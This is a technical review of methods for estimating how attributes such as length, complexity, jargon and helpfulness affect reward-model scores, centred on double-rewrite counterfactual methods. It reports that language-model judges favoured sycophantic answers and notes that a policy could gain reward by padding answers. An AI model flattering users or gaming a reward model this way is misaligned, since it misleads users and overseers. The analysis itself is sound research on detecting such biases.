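In the last dataset of the sentiment experiment, every long review is positive and every short review is negative, so a regression can't separate the two attributes. RATE still works because it creates the missing combinations. GPT-4o rewrites a long positive review as a short positive one, then rewrites that as another long positive one. RATE compares the two rewrites, which differ in length but are both positive.

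RATE also avoids a dilemma that Lin and colleagues faced, because it doesn't require a numerical description of the text. More detailed descriptions control for more of a text's attributes but can make the target attribute too predictable. RATE does require a rewriter that can convincingly produce the missing combinations of attributes, which is easier for some attributes than others. A short version of a positive review is easy to write, but a simple version of a technical answer that is equally helpful may not exist. In that case, the rewriter has to give up either simplicity or helpfulness.

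The estimates also depend on which responses are in the dataset. When all the long reviews are positive, the ATT measures the effect of length only in positive reviews. If length raised a reward model's scores for positive reviews and lowered them for negative ones, the ATT would change with the correlation between length and sentiment, even if every rewrite were perfect.

### Earlier work on text classifiers

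Researchers were comparing texts with edited versions of themselves before RATE, and much of the earlier work concerns classifiers. CausaLM (2021), by Feder and colleagues, trains a classifier to "forget" a concept in order to estimate the concept's effect, as Reber and colleagues describe it. For the benchmark CEBaB (2022), by Abraham and colleagues, human annotators edited restaurant reviews from the booking site OpenTable to change the opinion about one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise). Human edits are a good standard for judging other methods, but they are too expensive to collect for every new attribute and dataset.

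In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT edit the text. They told it which concept to change and which confounders to hold fixed, having identified the confounders from a diagram of what they think causes what. For example, to change the service in a restaurant review from bad to good, ChatGPT might replace a rude waiter with a friendly one and keep the praise for the lobster. They then compared the classifier's outputs for the original and edited reviews, so this is a single-rewrite method.

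Gat and colleagues used CEBaB to measure how far each method's estimates were from those based on human edits, with zero meaning a perfect match. ChatGPT's average error was 0.32 without examples and 0.30 with three examples in the prompt. A small model trained on human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. The best matching method, which looked for a similar existing review, had an error of 0.52, and choosing a review at random gave 0.66. Rewriting was much more accurate than matching, although matching can be up to 1,000 times faster.

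Averaging over ten ChatGPT rewrites of each review reduced the error from 0.32 to 0.29. Averaging reduces the error from random differences between rewrites, but not from changes that all ten share. Gat and colleagues also prove that counterfactual methods rank concepts in the right order of importance on average. Their proof assumes that the approximate counterfactuals produce the right prediction on average. A rewriter that tidies every text can violate this assumption if tidiness affects the predictions of the model being explained. RATE mainly adds a way to remove the error from such shared changes without human edits.

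### Explaining single decisions

A developer may also want to know why a reward model preferred one particular response to another. In *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) investigate this by editing both responses and checking which edits flip the preference. GPT-4o writes fifteen edited versions of each response, one for each attribute on a fixed list that includes helpfulness, complexity and verbosity. For each version, it finds the words relevant to the attribute and mainly changes those. The edits make the preferred response worse and the rejected one better.

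In one example, a user asks for advice about school exams. Rewriting the preferred answer to be vaguer lowers its score, but the reward model still scores it above the other answer. Rewriting it to encourage cheating lowers the score enough to flip the preference. Jiang and colleagues call an edit that flips the preference a counterfactual and one that doesn't a semifactual. They found at least one counterfactual for each of the two responses in 80% of comparisons from a dataset about helpfulness, but in only 33% of those from HelpSteer2, where the responses are much longer.

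Jiang and colleagues also count how often edits to each attribute flip the preference. The flip rate doesn't measure an attribute's effect, because it depends on the initial gap between the two responses' scores. An edit that lowers the preferred response's score by 0.5 flips the preference if the gap was 0.3 but not if it was 2. They acknowledge that a semifactual can also hide an edit that moved the score in the unexpected direction. Because they compare edited responses with unedited ones, GPT-4o's tidying can affect the result, as with single rewrites in general.

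Their method finds specific surprises that an average would hide. In one case, a small reward model gave a response a higher score after GPT-4o rewrote the response to be disrespectful to the user. Two larger models behaved similarly. RATE could detect this only if someone thought to test respectfulness and the effect was common enough to show up in the average.

Later work also uses counterfactual rewrites to train reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) assumes that perfect counterfactual texts can't be produced and uses imperfect ones as extra training data. *RewardExplainer* (2026) tries to improve the rewrites. Before GPT-5-mini adds or removes an attribute, the method checks whether the attribute applies to the response and finds the relevant passage. To test the rewrites, the researchers had two language models rate each edit in 50 pairs of responses from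 1 to 10 on how well it changed the attribute and little else. Direct ratings can catch a failure that the double rewrite misses, such as a list of songs that is removed and never restored. However, one of the two judges was GPT-5-mini, which also wrote the rewrites.

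## What if a rewrite changes more than the attribute it names?

Double rewriting cancels changes that GPT-4o makes in every rewrite, such as correcting typos, but not changes that depend on whether it is lengthening or shortening the text. If GPT-4o uses harder language whenever it lengthens an answer and plainer language whenever it shortens one, the two texts that RATE compares differ in complexity as well as length. The estimated effect of length then includes part of the effect of complexity.

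One of the ELI5 rewrites that Reber and colleagues print seems to change tone as well as length. In the original, someone asks, "When was the last time you compared an Orc IRL to WoW?" GPT-4o's longer version has 26 words and turns "compared" into "drew a comparison". The double rewrite has 14 words and goes back to "compare". ArmoRM gives the longer version 0.12 and the double rewrite 0.16, so the RATE difference is −0.04, but either the extra length or the stiff wording could have lowered the score. Reber and colleagues picked this example to illustrate GPT-4o's formal tone, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

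### What the second rewrite can't cancel

Let $\lambda$ be the effect of length and $\kappa$ the effect of complexity, and suppose the reward is a sum. Let $d$ be the share of complex texts among the longer versions minus the share among the shorter versions. Each RATE difference takes a text that GPT-4o rewrote to be long and subtracts the score of one that it rewrote to be short, so

$$\tau_{\text{RATE}}=\lambda+d\,\kappa.$$

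In the cancellation example, length has an effect of +0.6 and complexity an effect of −1. If 80% of the longer versions are complex and 20% of the shorter ones are, then $d = 0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$ and the estimate is 0.6 + 0.6 × (−1) = 0. The naive difference was zero for the same reason, so the two rewrites did not remove the cancellation.

The formula has the same form as the naive difference, $\alpha+\varphi\beta$. But $\varphi$ describes the dataset, so a researcher can change it by choosing different responses. Changing $d$, which describes the rewriter, takes a different rewriter or instruction.

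RATE's proof excludes this case by assuming that all rewrites draw their off-target attributes from one distribution. If rewrites towards "longer" draw from $P_{\text{long}}$ and rewrites towards "shorter" from $P_{\text{short}}$, the two terms that should cancel leave a remainder,

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{long}}}[R_\xi]-\mathbb{E}_{P_{\text{short}}}[R_\xi],$$

which is $d\kappa$ in this example.

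A single-rewrite comparison measures the effect of the first rewrite on the score, while RATE measures the effect of the second. GPT-4o fixes most typos in the first rewrite and has few left to fix in the second, so typo fixes barely affect RATE. But when GPT-4o lengthens a short answer and then shortens it again, the second rewrite removes the technical language along with the extra words.

Small effects are the easiest to miss. If length had an effect of only 0.1, a $d$ of 0.1 would be enough to hide it. For example, 55% of the longer versions and 45% of the shorter ones might be complex, a difference that someone reading a sample of rewrites would probably not notice.

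### Why a stable estimate doesn't rule this out

RATE's estimate for helpfulness stayed stable when Reber and colleagues varied the correlation between helpfulness and complexity. In the cancellation example, the estimate for length would be just as stable with $d=0.6$:

| Correlation of length and complexity in the data | Naive difference | RATE with $d=0$ | RATE with $d=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|
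| 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

The last column has the same wrong value in every row. RATE doesn't depend on $\varphi$, so changing $\varphi$ can't reveal an error that comes from $d$.

A rewriter's side effects may depend on the text it starts from, since a simple answer has more room to become complex than a complex one does. Even if $d$ differs between simple and complex originals, the ATE can stay the same across datasets, because Reber and colleagues kept half of the responses complex at every correlation. If $d$ were 0.8 for simple originals and 0.4 for complex ones, the average would always be 0.6.

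The ATT and ATU would change with the correlation, though. At a correlation of 1, every long original is complex and every short one is simple, so the ATT would be 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the ATU would be 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. At a correlation of 0, both would be zero. Plotting the ATT and ATU separately would be a better check than plotting the ATE, but it would still not reveal a side effect that is the same for all originals.

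The sentiment experiment could detect such a side effect because the expected length effect was close to zero. However, it tested only for changes in sentiment, not complexity.

### When the effects don't add up

RATE can also fail when $d$ is zero, if the effect of length depends on complexity. Suppose that making a simple response longer raises its reward by 0.6, but making a complex one longer lowers its reward by 0.2. In a dataset where 80% of the responses are simple, the average effect of length is

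$$0.8\times0.6+0.2\times(-0.2)=0.44.$$

Now suppose that GPT-4o's formal style makes every rewrite complex, whether it lengthens or shortens the answer. The longer and shorter versions are equally complex, so there is no direction-dependent error. But RATE then compares only complex texts, and its estimate is −0.2. This estimate is correct for answers written in GPT-4o's style but has the wrong sign for the dataset.

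To put this in a formula, add an interaction term $\mu$, the amount by which the effect of length changes when a response is complex. Here $\mu=-0.8$. If $q$ is the share of complex texts among the longer versions, then

$$\tau_{\text{RATE}}=\lambda+d\,\kappa+q\,\mu.$$

Without the last term, only a difference between the two directions would affect the estimate. The last term means that a habit GPT-4o has in both directions also affects it, because the habit changes $q$. RATE's additivity assumption rules out this effect, but the assumption is more plausible for punctuation than for complexity.

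### Can a rewriter change helpfulness alone?

A rewriter can at least try to lengthen an answer with padding and leave everything else unchanged. Helpfulness is harder to change on its own because it depends on whether the answer is correct, complete, clear and relevant to the question. A rewriter has to change at least one of these to change helpfulness.

GPT-4o changed more than helpfulness in some of the HelpSteer rewrites that Reber and colleagues print. To make a description of anxiety treatments unhelpful, it wrote "There are pills and talking." This is much shorter, simpler and vaguer than the original, and ArmoRM's score fell from 0.164 to 0.047. Another original, which the dataset labels as helpful, is just the words "Horse racing". GPT-4o made it less helpful by expanding it into a much longer definition of the sport. A third text, about Jesus and a woman at a well, apparently didn't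 change in either rewrite, since all three versions have the same score. Cases like that pull the estimate towards zero.

Reber and colleagues acknowledge that not showing GPT-4o the prompt could be a problem for complex attributes like helpfulness, since whether "Horse racing" is exactly what the user wanted depends on the prompt. Safety tuning also makes models less likely to write unhelpful text, so rewrites that make a response less helpful may be weaker or odder than those that change it back.

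The rewriting instructions in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* do include the question, along with an analysis of how the new version should differ. They also tell the model to keep the original meaning and structure and to change only the specified elements. These instructions would probably have avoided some of the failures above. But telling the model to change nothing else isn't evidence that it complied, and RATE's instructions also told it to change nothing else.

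A more basic question is what "the effect of helpfulness" means. Reber and colleagues say that some ambiguity in interventions is unavoidable and cite *Does water kill?* (2016), an article by the epidemiologist Miguel Hernán. The question in its title can't be answered without specifying how much water, and whether a person drinks it or falls into it. Epidemiologists call an intervention ill-defined when details like these are missing.

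In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to edited text, arguing that every edit is a compound treatment because it combines the attribute with the particular words that express it. The attribute has a single effect only if every way of expressing it leads to the same outcome, an assumption called treatment variation irrelevance.

This assumption is unlikely to hold for helpfulness. Suppose a reward model adds 0.5 when a rewrite supplies a missing fact and 0.1 when it adds a friendly opening. A rewriter that supplies a missing fact in 80% of rewrites and adds a friendly opening in the other 20% would give an estimate of 0.42. If the proportions were reversed, the estimate would be 0.18. Both estimates would be correct and both would be called the effect of helpfulness, but they measure different mixes of changes.

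### If the instruction defines the attribute

Reber and colleagues reply that the instruction defines the attribute, so a researcher can make a vague word like "helpful" more precise by describing the intended change in ordinary language. Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024) take a similar view in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, which studies questions such as whether angrier social media posts get more attention. In their framework, the rewrite itself implicitly defines the treatment. By this reasoning, any change in vocabulary that comes with a longer answer is part of the effect of length.

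This makes the estimate meaningful, and sometimes it is the one a developer needs. If the developer plans to ask a policy for more detailed answers and the policy writes like GPT-4o, length and vocabulary will change together, so the developer needs to know their combined effect.

But this reply gives up the distinction that the rewrites were supposed to make. In the cancellation example, the combined effect is zero, yet a policy could still gain 0.6 reward by padding its answers in plain language. The reply also fits badly with an instruction to change nothing else, because if GPT-4o makes a text more complex, it has failed to carry out the intervention that the instruction defines.

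Guo and colleagues concede that a prompt may not isolate one aspect of language. They found no significant bias when they inspected their own texts by hand, but they recommend that anyone who uses their method check the rewrites, for instance with human annotators.

Even in epidemiology, researchers dispute how precise an intervention has to be. In *Authors’ Reply to*, part of an exchange with VanderWeele and colleagues, Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) ask what makes an intervention well defined and complain that their opponents leave this unclear. For reward models, a workable answer is to try several versions of the intervention. A researcher could lengthen answers by repeating points, by spelling out steps and by adding examples, then estimate the effect of each. If the estimates are close, the vagueness of "longer" does little harm. If they differ, the researcher should report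 them separately, since their average depends on how often the rewriter uses each version.

### Measuring the other attributes in every rewrite

The most direct test is to measure $d$ by rating every longer and shorter version for complexity and comparing the averages. This is RATE with a complexity rating in place of the reward, and it needs no new rewrites. The sentiment experiment was a test of this kind, with a sentiment classifier as the scorer.

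*VoirDire* (2026) uses rewrites to study how irrelevant attributes affect language models that act as judges. It divides the difference between two scores into four parts: the intended change, accidental changes to the quality being judged, other unintended changes, and noise in the judge. Its checks on the rewrites should keep errors small compared with the intended change, but don't have to eliminate them. For length, this means that $d\kappa$ should be small compared with $\lambda$, which a small $d$ doesn't guarantee if complexity has a large effect.

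If $d$ isn't small, a second set of rewrites can help to correct for it. Suppose the researcher also uses RATE to estimate the effect of complexity, and let $d'$ be the share of long texts among the complex versions minus the share among the simple ones. The two estimates are

$$\tau_L=\lambda+d\,\kappa,\qquad \tau_C=\kappa+d'\lambda,$$

and solving for the effect of length gives

$$\lambda=\frac{\tau_L-d\,\tau_C}{1-d\,d'}.$$

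In the cancellation example with $d=0.6$ and $d'=0.3$, RATE would estimate 0 for length and −1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = −0.82 for complexity. The formula then gives 0.492/0.82 = 0.6, which is the true effect of length.

But the correction depends on accurate measurements. If a classifier is right about complexity only 80% of the time, for complex and simple texts alike, it will measure $d$ as 0.36 instead of 0.6. The corrected length effect would then be about 0.33, a little over half of the true value. Errors of this size are realistic, since trained annotators agreed only moderately about complexity in HelpSteer2.

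An automatic readability formula wouldn't have that problem, but its score can reflect length rather than complexity. The Flesch–Kincaid formula puts the long version of the question about Orcs at roughly a tenth-grade level and the short one at a fourth-grade level. About three-quarters of that gap comes from words per sentence, so the long version would score as more complex even if its vocabulary were no harder.

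This test is also limited because it detects only the changes the researcher thought to measure. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes that expanding a response can alter its fluency, style and perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable a language model finds the text) even when the expansion adds no information. A complexity rating would miss most of these changes. Checking the rewrites therefore requires some of the attribute listing that RATE otherwise avoids.

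### Comparing with neutral paraphrases

Yang and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a list. They worry that a language model's answers may change after any edit, so they compare each targeted edit with a paraphrase that should preserve the meaning. GPT-5.2 writes the paraphrases, which are meant to change the same proportion of tokens as the targeted edit. For example, swapping the patient's gender in a 58-token question about painful arms changed one token, and the matching paraphrase changed "somewhat" to "fairly".

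The paper tests models that answer questions, not reward models. On 919 medical exam questions where gender shouldn't matter, swapping the patient's gender changed an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing the question changed the answer 14.1% of the time, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but statistically significant difference. Without the paraphrase comparison, both models would have looked much more sensitive to gender.

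Yang and colleagues then repeated part of an earlier study, MedPerturb, which had found that gender and writing style affect the medical advice language models give. They tested two Llama models on 100 cases, with four kinds of edit, three questions about treatment and five measures of how much the answers changed. In only five of the 120 resulting comparisons did the edits' effects differ significantly from those of the paraphrases. All five were for the smaller model and involved edits that added colourful language.

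The smaller model changed its answer about managing the problem at home in 6% of cases when the paraphrase changed 5% of the tokens, and in 14% of cases when it changed 60%. A researcher who compared a small targeted edit with a large paraphrase could therefore miss a real effect.

The method can still detect effects. When Yang and colleagues asked the smaller model whether the patient was male, swapping the gender changed 87% of its answers, 84 percentage points more than paraphrasing did. They also asked two Qwen models whether the subjects of short biographies were professors or nurses. Changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which rarely changed the answer but clearly differed from the effect of a paraphrase.

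A paraphrase baseline would be most useful in reward-model studies that count how often an edit reverses a preference, since any edit might cause some reversals. It is less useful for RATE, which averages positive and negative score differences, so random score changes caused by wording mostly cancel. In a study that rewrites each response only once, researchers could use the average score change from neutral paraphrases to estimate the gain from GPT-4o's tidying, then subtract it. RATE's second rewrite serves much the same purpose.

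It also misses the same problem. In the cancellation example with $d=0.6$, neither lengthening nor a paraphrase that keeps length and complexity fixed changes the score on average. We would conclude from the comparison that length has no effect, when the true effect is 0.6.

The researcher could, however, use paraphrases to check what a double rewrite loses. They could have GPT-4o paraphrase a helpful answer twice, without ever making it unhelpful, and compare the result's score with that of the double rewrite. Both texts should be as helpful as the original. In the example of the hit songs from the early 2000s, the paraphrased answer would presumably still list the songs that the double rewrite had lost. If the two scores differed greatly, the researcher would have reason not to trust the estimate for helpfulness.

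Yang and colleagues point out that the paraphrases used as a baseline don't always preserve meaning, which makes the baseline too large and real effects harder to detect. A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't show that an attribute has no effect. Large edits are also hard to match. For edits of up to 5% of the tokens, 97.5% of the paraphrases came within half a percentage point of the target, compared with only 22% for edits of more than 20%. Length rewrites are usually in the over-20% range. For example, expanding the ELI5 answer about stretching from 70 words to 120 meant adding at least 50 words, or about 70% of the original length.

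### Instructions that fix the length

When the target is complexity or helpfulness, the researcher can tell the rewriter how long each version should be, which could matter because length may also affect the score. In one example from Reber and colleagues, GPT-4o's complex version of an answer about biased writing has 88 words and an ArmoRM score of 0.162, while its simple version has 77 words and a score of 0.154. The gap in scores may reflect the vocabulary, the eleven extra words or both. In a more extreme case, the original was the single word "Drama", and making it complex meant writing at least a full sentence.

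An instruction could require both versions to have, say, between 80 and 85 words. This is much easier to enforce than an instruction to keep complexity the same, because software can count the words and send back any version outside the range. The word limit would bring $d'$, the difference in length between complex and simple versions, close to zero.

Holding length constant can introduce a different error, though. Explaining a technical idea in plain language usually takes more words than using the technical term, so a simpler version of the same length may have to leave something out. The estimated effect of complexity would then include the effect of the missing content.

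Instructions about length can also change the content in ways that are hard to predict. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) examines an attention head, a component inside a language model, whose activity is correlated with unfair answers. The researchers tested whether the head simply responds to length. They used answers to the same 60 questions under four prompts, including one that asked for a detailed explanation and one that asked for a single short sentence. Across all answers, the head's score had a correlation of −0.76 with length, but within the four groups that correlation was strongly negative in one, near zero in another and positive in a third. The correlation with unfairness had the same sign in all four, so the researchers rejected the length explanation.

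The request for short answers also affected whether responses named social groups, although the instructions had mentioned neither fairness nor such groups. In one comparison, 12 of 13 fair responses named no protected group, because a terse refusal tends to mention a trait such as gender without naming men or women. Length alone explained 1% of the variance in the head's score, while length and whether the response named a group together explained 53%. A reward model might not respond to the same words, but the example shows that a request for brevity can change which words appear, and that those words can affect a score much more than length does.

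### Rewriting to all four combinations

The best design for separating length from complexity is a two-by-two factorial design, in which the rewrite instruction specifies both attributes. The rewriter turns each response into four versions with the same content: short and simple, long and simple, short and complex, and long and complex. The reward model scores all four, and the researcher averages the scores for each combination.

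If the rewriter follows the instructions, the reward model from the cancellation example would give these averages:

| | Simple | Complex | Effect of complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Long | 0.6 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Effect of length | +0.6 | +0.6 | |

The effect of length is the average of the two differences between long and short versions:

$$\tfrac12\big[(0.6-0)+(-0.4-(-1.0))\big]=0.6.$$

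The same calculation gives an effect of −1 for complexity. It recovers both real effects because the long versions are complex exactly as often as the short ones. With ordinary length rewrites and $d=0.6$, the long versions would be complex much more often, and the measured length effect would disappear.

The table also shows whether the effects interact. Here they don't, because length raises the score by 0.6 in both simple and complex text. If the long, complex versions averaged −1.2 instead of −0.4, length would raise the score by 0.6 in simple text and lower it by 0.2 in complex text, as in the earlier example. The overall average of +0.2 would not describe the effect in either kind of text. If researchers report all four averages, others can calculate the effect for their own mix of simple and complex text. With the −1.2 average, for example, the effect of length would be +0.44 in a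 dataset with 80% simple responses.

The researcher would still have to check the rewrites. GPT-4o might use harder language in the long, complex versions than in the short, complex ones, which would again confound length with complexity, though to a lesser degree. Some combinations are also hard to write. A long, simple version of a technical answer may lose its caveats, and a short, complex one may leave out a step. Someone who knows the prompt could rate all four versions for helpfulness and discard any response whose versions get different ratings, but the results would then apply only to topics that can be explained equally well in all four ways.

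Cost is a smaller obstacle. Each response would need four rewrites instead of RATE's two, which would roughly double the price. Adding helpfulness as a third attribute would require eight versions. Half of them would have to be less helpful than the others at the same length and complexity, the kind of rewrite GPT-4o was worst at.

No published study appears to have used this design on reward models. Reber and colleagues came closest when they sampled existing responses from the four combinations of two attributes. But the rewrites in those experiments changed only the target attribute, and GPT-4o had to hold the other one fixed even though the instructions didn't name it.

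## What do reward models turn out to reward when measured?

Reber and colleagues applied RATE to three leading reward models (FsfairX, ArmoRM and OffsetBias), using film reviews, ELI5 answers and HelpSteer responses. The estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness on reward were much smaller than the naive differences, while the estimated effect of sentiment was larger.

Reber and colleagues print ArmoRM scores for eight original ELI5 answers, four long and four short. The long answers score 0.014 higher on average, but RATE's average difference for the same answers is only 0.002. Most of the 0.014 difference in this tiny sample therefore comes from differences other than length, either between the answers or between the questions.

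Reber and colleagues suggest that "length bias" may be mainly an artifact of naive evaluation. This is plausible for ELI5, where someone who knows a subject well probably writes more about it. But they tested only three models, and a small overall effect can be the average of large, opposite effects on different kinds of question.

The gap for helpfulness is harder to interpret because the naive difference may be too high and the RATE estimate too low. RATE can understate this effect because GPT-4o can't restore facts that it deleted in the first rewrite, as happened with the list of hit songs.

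For sentiment, the naive difference could be smaller because something else lowers the scores of positive texts; perhaps people who disliked a film write more detailed reviews. The rewrites may also change more than sentiment. In one example from HH-RLHF, a dataset of assistant conversations, an answer lists what a criminal justice degree "is able to" provide, and GPT-4o's negative version lists what it is "unable to" provide. ArmoRM scores the negative version 0.039 and the version rewritten back to positive 0.109. RATE counts the whole gap of 0.070 as an effect of sentiment, although the negative version is presumably also factually wrong.

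### Did OffsetBias lose its length bias?

Park, Jwa and colleagues at the Korean company NCSOFT released OffsetBias in 2024. They made it by tuning FsfairX on debiased data to remove several biases, including a preference for long answers.

In the October 2024 version of their paper, Reber and colleagues concluded that the tuning had removed the length bias and "incidentally penalized" complexity. In the 2025 conference version, they write that the improvement on length is smaller than it first appears, and that the tuning *may* have penalised complexity.

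The later wording is easier to defend. RATE's length estimate for FsfairX was already far below the naive difference, so there was less length bias to remove than people had thought. A new complexity penalty could also make length bias seem to shrink. In the invented numbers below, length and complexity have a correlation of 0.6, and tuning changes the effect of complexity from +0.3 to −0.2 without changing the effect of length.

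| | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| True effect of length | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| True effect of complexity | +0.30 | −0.20 |
| Naive length difference | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| RATE for length, if rewrites leave complexity alone | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| RATE for length, if longer versions are complex 30 points more often | 0.29 | 0.14 |

The naive difference falls by almost 80%, and a developer would probably report that the length bias was nearly gone. RATE's estimate is correct if GPT-4o changes only length. If GPT-4o also uses harder language in its longer versions, the estimate falls by about half, even though the model rewards length as much as before.

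Both reward models score the same rewrites, so one might hope that GPT-4o's side effects cancel when we compare the models. They cancel only if the two models treat complexity alike. With $d$ as the difference in complexity between longer and shorter versions, the change in RATE's length estimate is

$$\Delta\tau_{\text{RATE}}=\Delta\lambda+d\,\Delta\kappa,$$

where $\Delta\lambda$ and $\Delta\kappa$ are the changes in the true effects of length and complexity. If tuning really did create a complexity penalty, $\Delta\kappa$ isn't zero, and some of the apparent improvement on length may belong to it. Reber and colleagues report no measurement of $d$.

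Standardising also complicates the measurement, because tuning that spreads out a model's scores shrinks every standardised effect, including those the tuning was not meant to change.

The debiasing data may have caused the complexity penalty. Training a model not to reward answers for looking impressive could easily lower its scores for technical language too. Confirming this would require tuning FsfairX with and without the debiasing data and comparing the effect of complexity in the two models.

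### Padding and jargon, judged by models and by people

The results for length are less reassuring in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025), which compared reward models' choices with people's choices on the same rewritten answers. The study covered five attributes: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness.

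The researchers used 100 queries for each attribute. Those for length, structure and jargon were one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o answered each query, and RATE's double rewrites produced one version with more of the attribute and one with less. Unlike RATE, the test counts how often the version with more of the attribute scores higher and ignores the size of the difference.

Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers themselves judged the pairs for vagueness, where the queries were about research on language processing. They hired online workers in the United States and Britain to judge the other attributes.

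The four reward models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same 80,000-pair Skywork collection, which includes HelpSteer2 and the OffsetBias data. On average, they scored the longer answer higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They scored the answer with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They scored the vaguer answer higher in about 61% of pairs.

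With about 100 pairs, sampling error is up to 10 percentage points either way, so the models' preference for longer answers is only just distinguishable from an even split. The evidence that the models differ from people is much stronger. The models favoured jargon more than people did, though they showed no clear preference for it over plain language.

The length result doesn't contradict RATE's small estimates. A model can score the longer answer higher in 60% of pairs and still show a small average effect if the margins are tiny. The reward models and starting texts also differed.

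The length rewrites may also change more than length. To illustrate padding, Bharadwaj and colleagues expand a 10-word sentence about exercise to 41 words. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a recommended 30 minutes a day and phrases such as "muscular fortification". A reward model could favour the longer version for its extra information, and a person could dislike it for its phrasing, without either responding to length itself.

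People also disagreed with each other about length. Bharadwaj and colleagues dropped ties and three-way splits. They counted a unanimous vote as 100% agreement and a two-to-one vote as 66.7%, so average agreement could not fall below 66.7%. It was 71.9% for length, so the vote was unanimous on only about one pair in six. For jargon it was 77.3%, or about one pair in three. Even a reward model that matched typical human taste would often disagree with majorities this narrow.

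For jargon, the models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs. A model that chose the jargon version at random 47.5% of the time would disagree in about 48.5%. So the models were no better than chance at identifying the pairs in which people preferred the jargon version.

Three general-purpose language models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) did no better overall. They disagreed with people most about length and vagueness, and they chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

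### Does the jargon result fit a complexity penalty?

A rate of 47.5% is compatible with a small penalty, a small reward or no effect, so it neither confirms nor rules out the penalty that Reber and colleagues suspected in OffsetBias. The rate is also a poor guide to the average effect on the score. If the jargon version won 47% of pairs by 0.1 and lost 53% by 0.5, jargon would lower the score by about 0.22 on average, a substantial penalty despite a nearly even split.

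The two studies also measured different things. HelpSteer's complexity scale includes expertise, so a more complex answer may contain deeper content. Bharadwaj and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to use "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon" for technically proficient readers. Their queries were short and general, and their hired judges were not chosen for technical knowledge. A reward model could reasonably give higher scores to expert answers and lower scores to needless jargon.

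The shared training data are weak evidence. If the OffsetBias pairs were enough to create a strong complexity penalty, models trained on a collection that includes them might be expected to show it. But the collection contains a lot of other data, which could have diluted or reversed the effect.

### Why the models may have learned this

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for a cause in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork collection. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time. When only one was structured as a list, they had chosen it 65.5% of the time.

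The contrast between 54.4% and 20.9% for jargon looks like a proxy effect in human choices. In ordinary data, technical answers may win because they are more accurate or complete. When GPT-4o changes the vocabulary and keeps most of the content, people usually prefer the plain version. Bharadwaj and colleagues similarly explain that attributes in the training data occur alongside other factors, while the rewrites make a single attribute stand out. Part of the contrast may also come from different questions and judges.

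They also correlated the amount of each attribute with choices on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five attributes, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. This supports their view that the models rely too heavily on these attributes. It is weaker evidence that imbalances in the training data cause this, because they didn't train a model on data without the imbalances.

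### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues made new training pairs from ones in which neither answer had the attribute. They had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer and kept that answer labeled as rejected. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per attribute. For structure and jargon, they also added some ordinary conversations.

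The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. In the last column, a negative number means better agreement with people.

| Attribute | Change in how often the altered answer scores higher | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
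| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

Retraining clearly helped with jargon and vagueness. The retrained models scored the jargon version higher in about 22% of pairs, almost the same rate as people. They also favoured the longer answer less often, but their agreement with people on length barely changed. A model can choose the longer answer as often as people do overall and still choose it in pairs where people prefer the shorter one.

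Disagreement with human choices rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, though the confidence intervals for both changes include zero. Before retraining, the models favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. Training that always puts the attribute in the losing answer can only lower these rates, so it moved the models away from human choices. A developer might welcome that for sycophancy, since developers presumably don't want a model to flatter users as much as users would like.

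The new pairs also have a flaw that double rewriting was designed to avoid: GPT-4o has rewritten the losing answer but not the winner. A model trained on them could therefore learn to score GPT-4o's style lower instead of the attribute. The before-and-after test wouldn't detect this because both of its answers are GPT-4o rewrites. But the large drops for jargon and vagueness probably reflect the attributes themselves, since a general penalty for GPT-4o's style would apply to both answers and cancel out.

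A single round of retraining on the combined pairs for length, jargon and vagueness improved the models on all three. They then scored the longer answer higher in 45.2% of pairs, the jargon version in just over 23% and the vague version in 38.5%. Their accuracy on RewardBench fell by about 0.9%.

### Five newer models and a test with maths problems

One difficulty in these studies is that a longer answer may really be better. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this by using school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, where a solution can become longer without its final answer becoming more correct.

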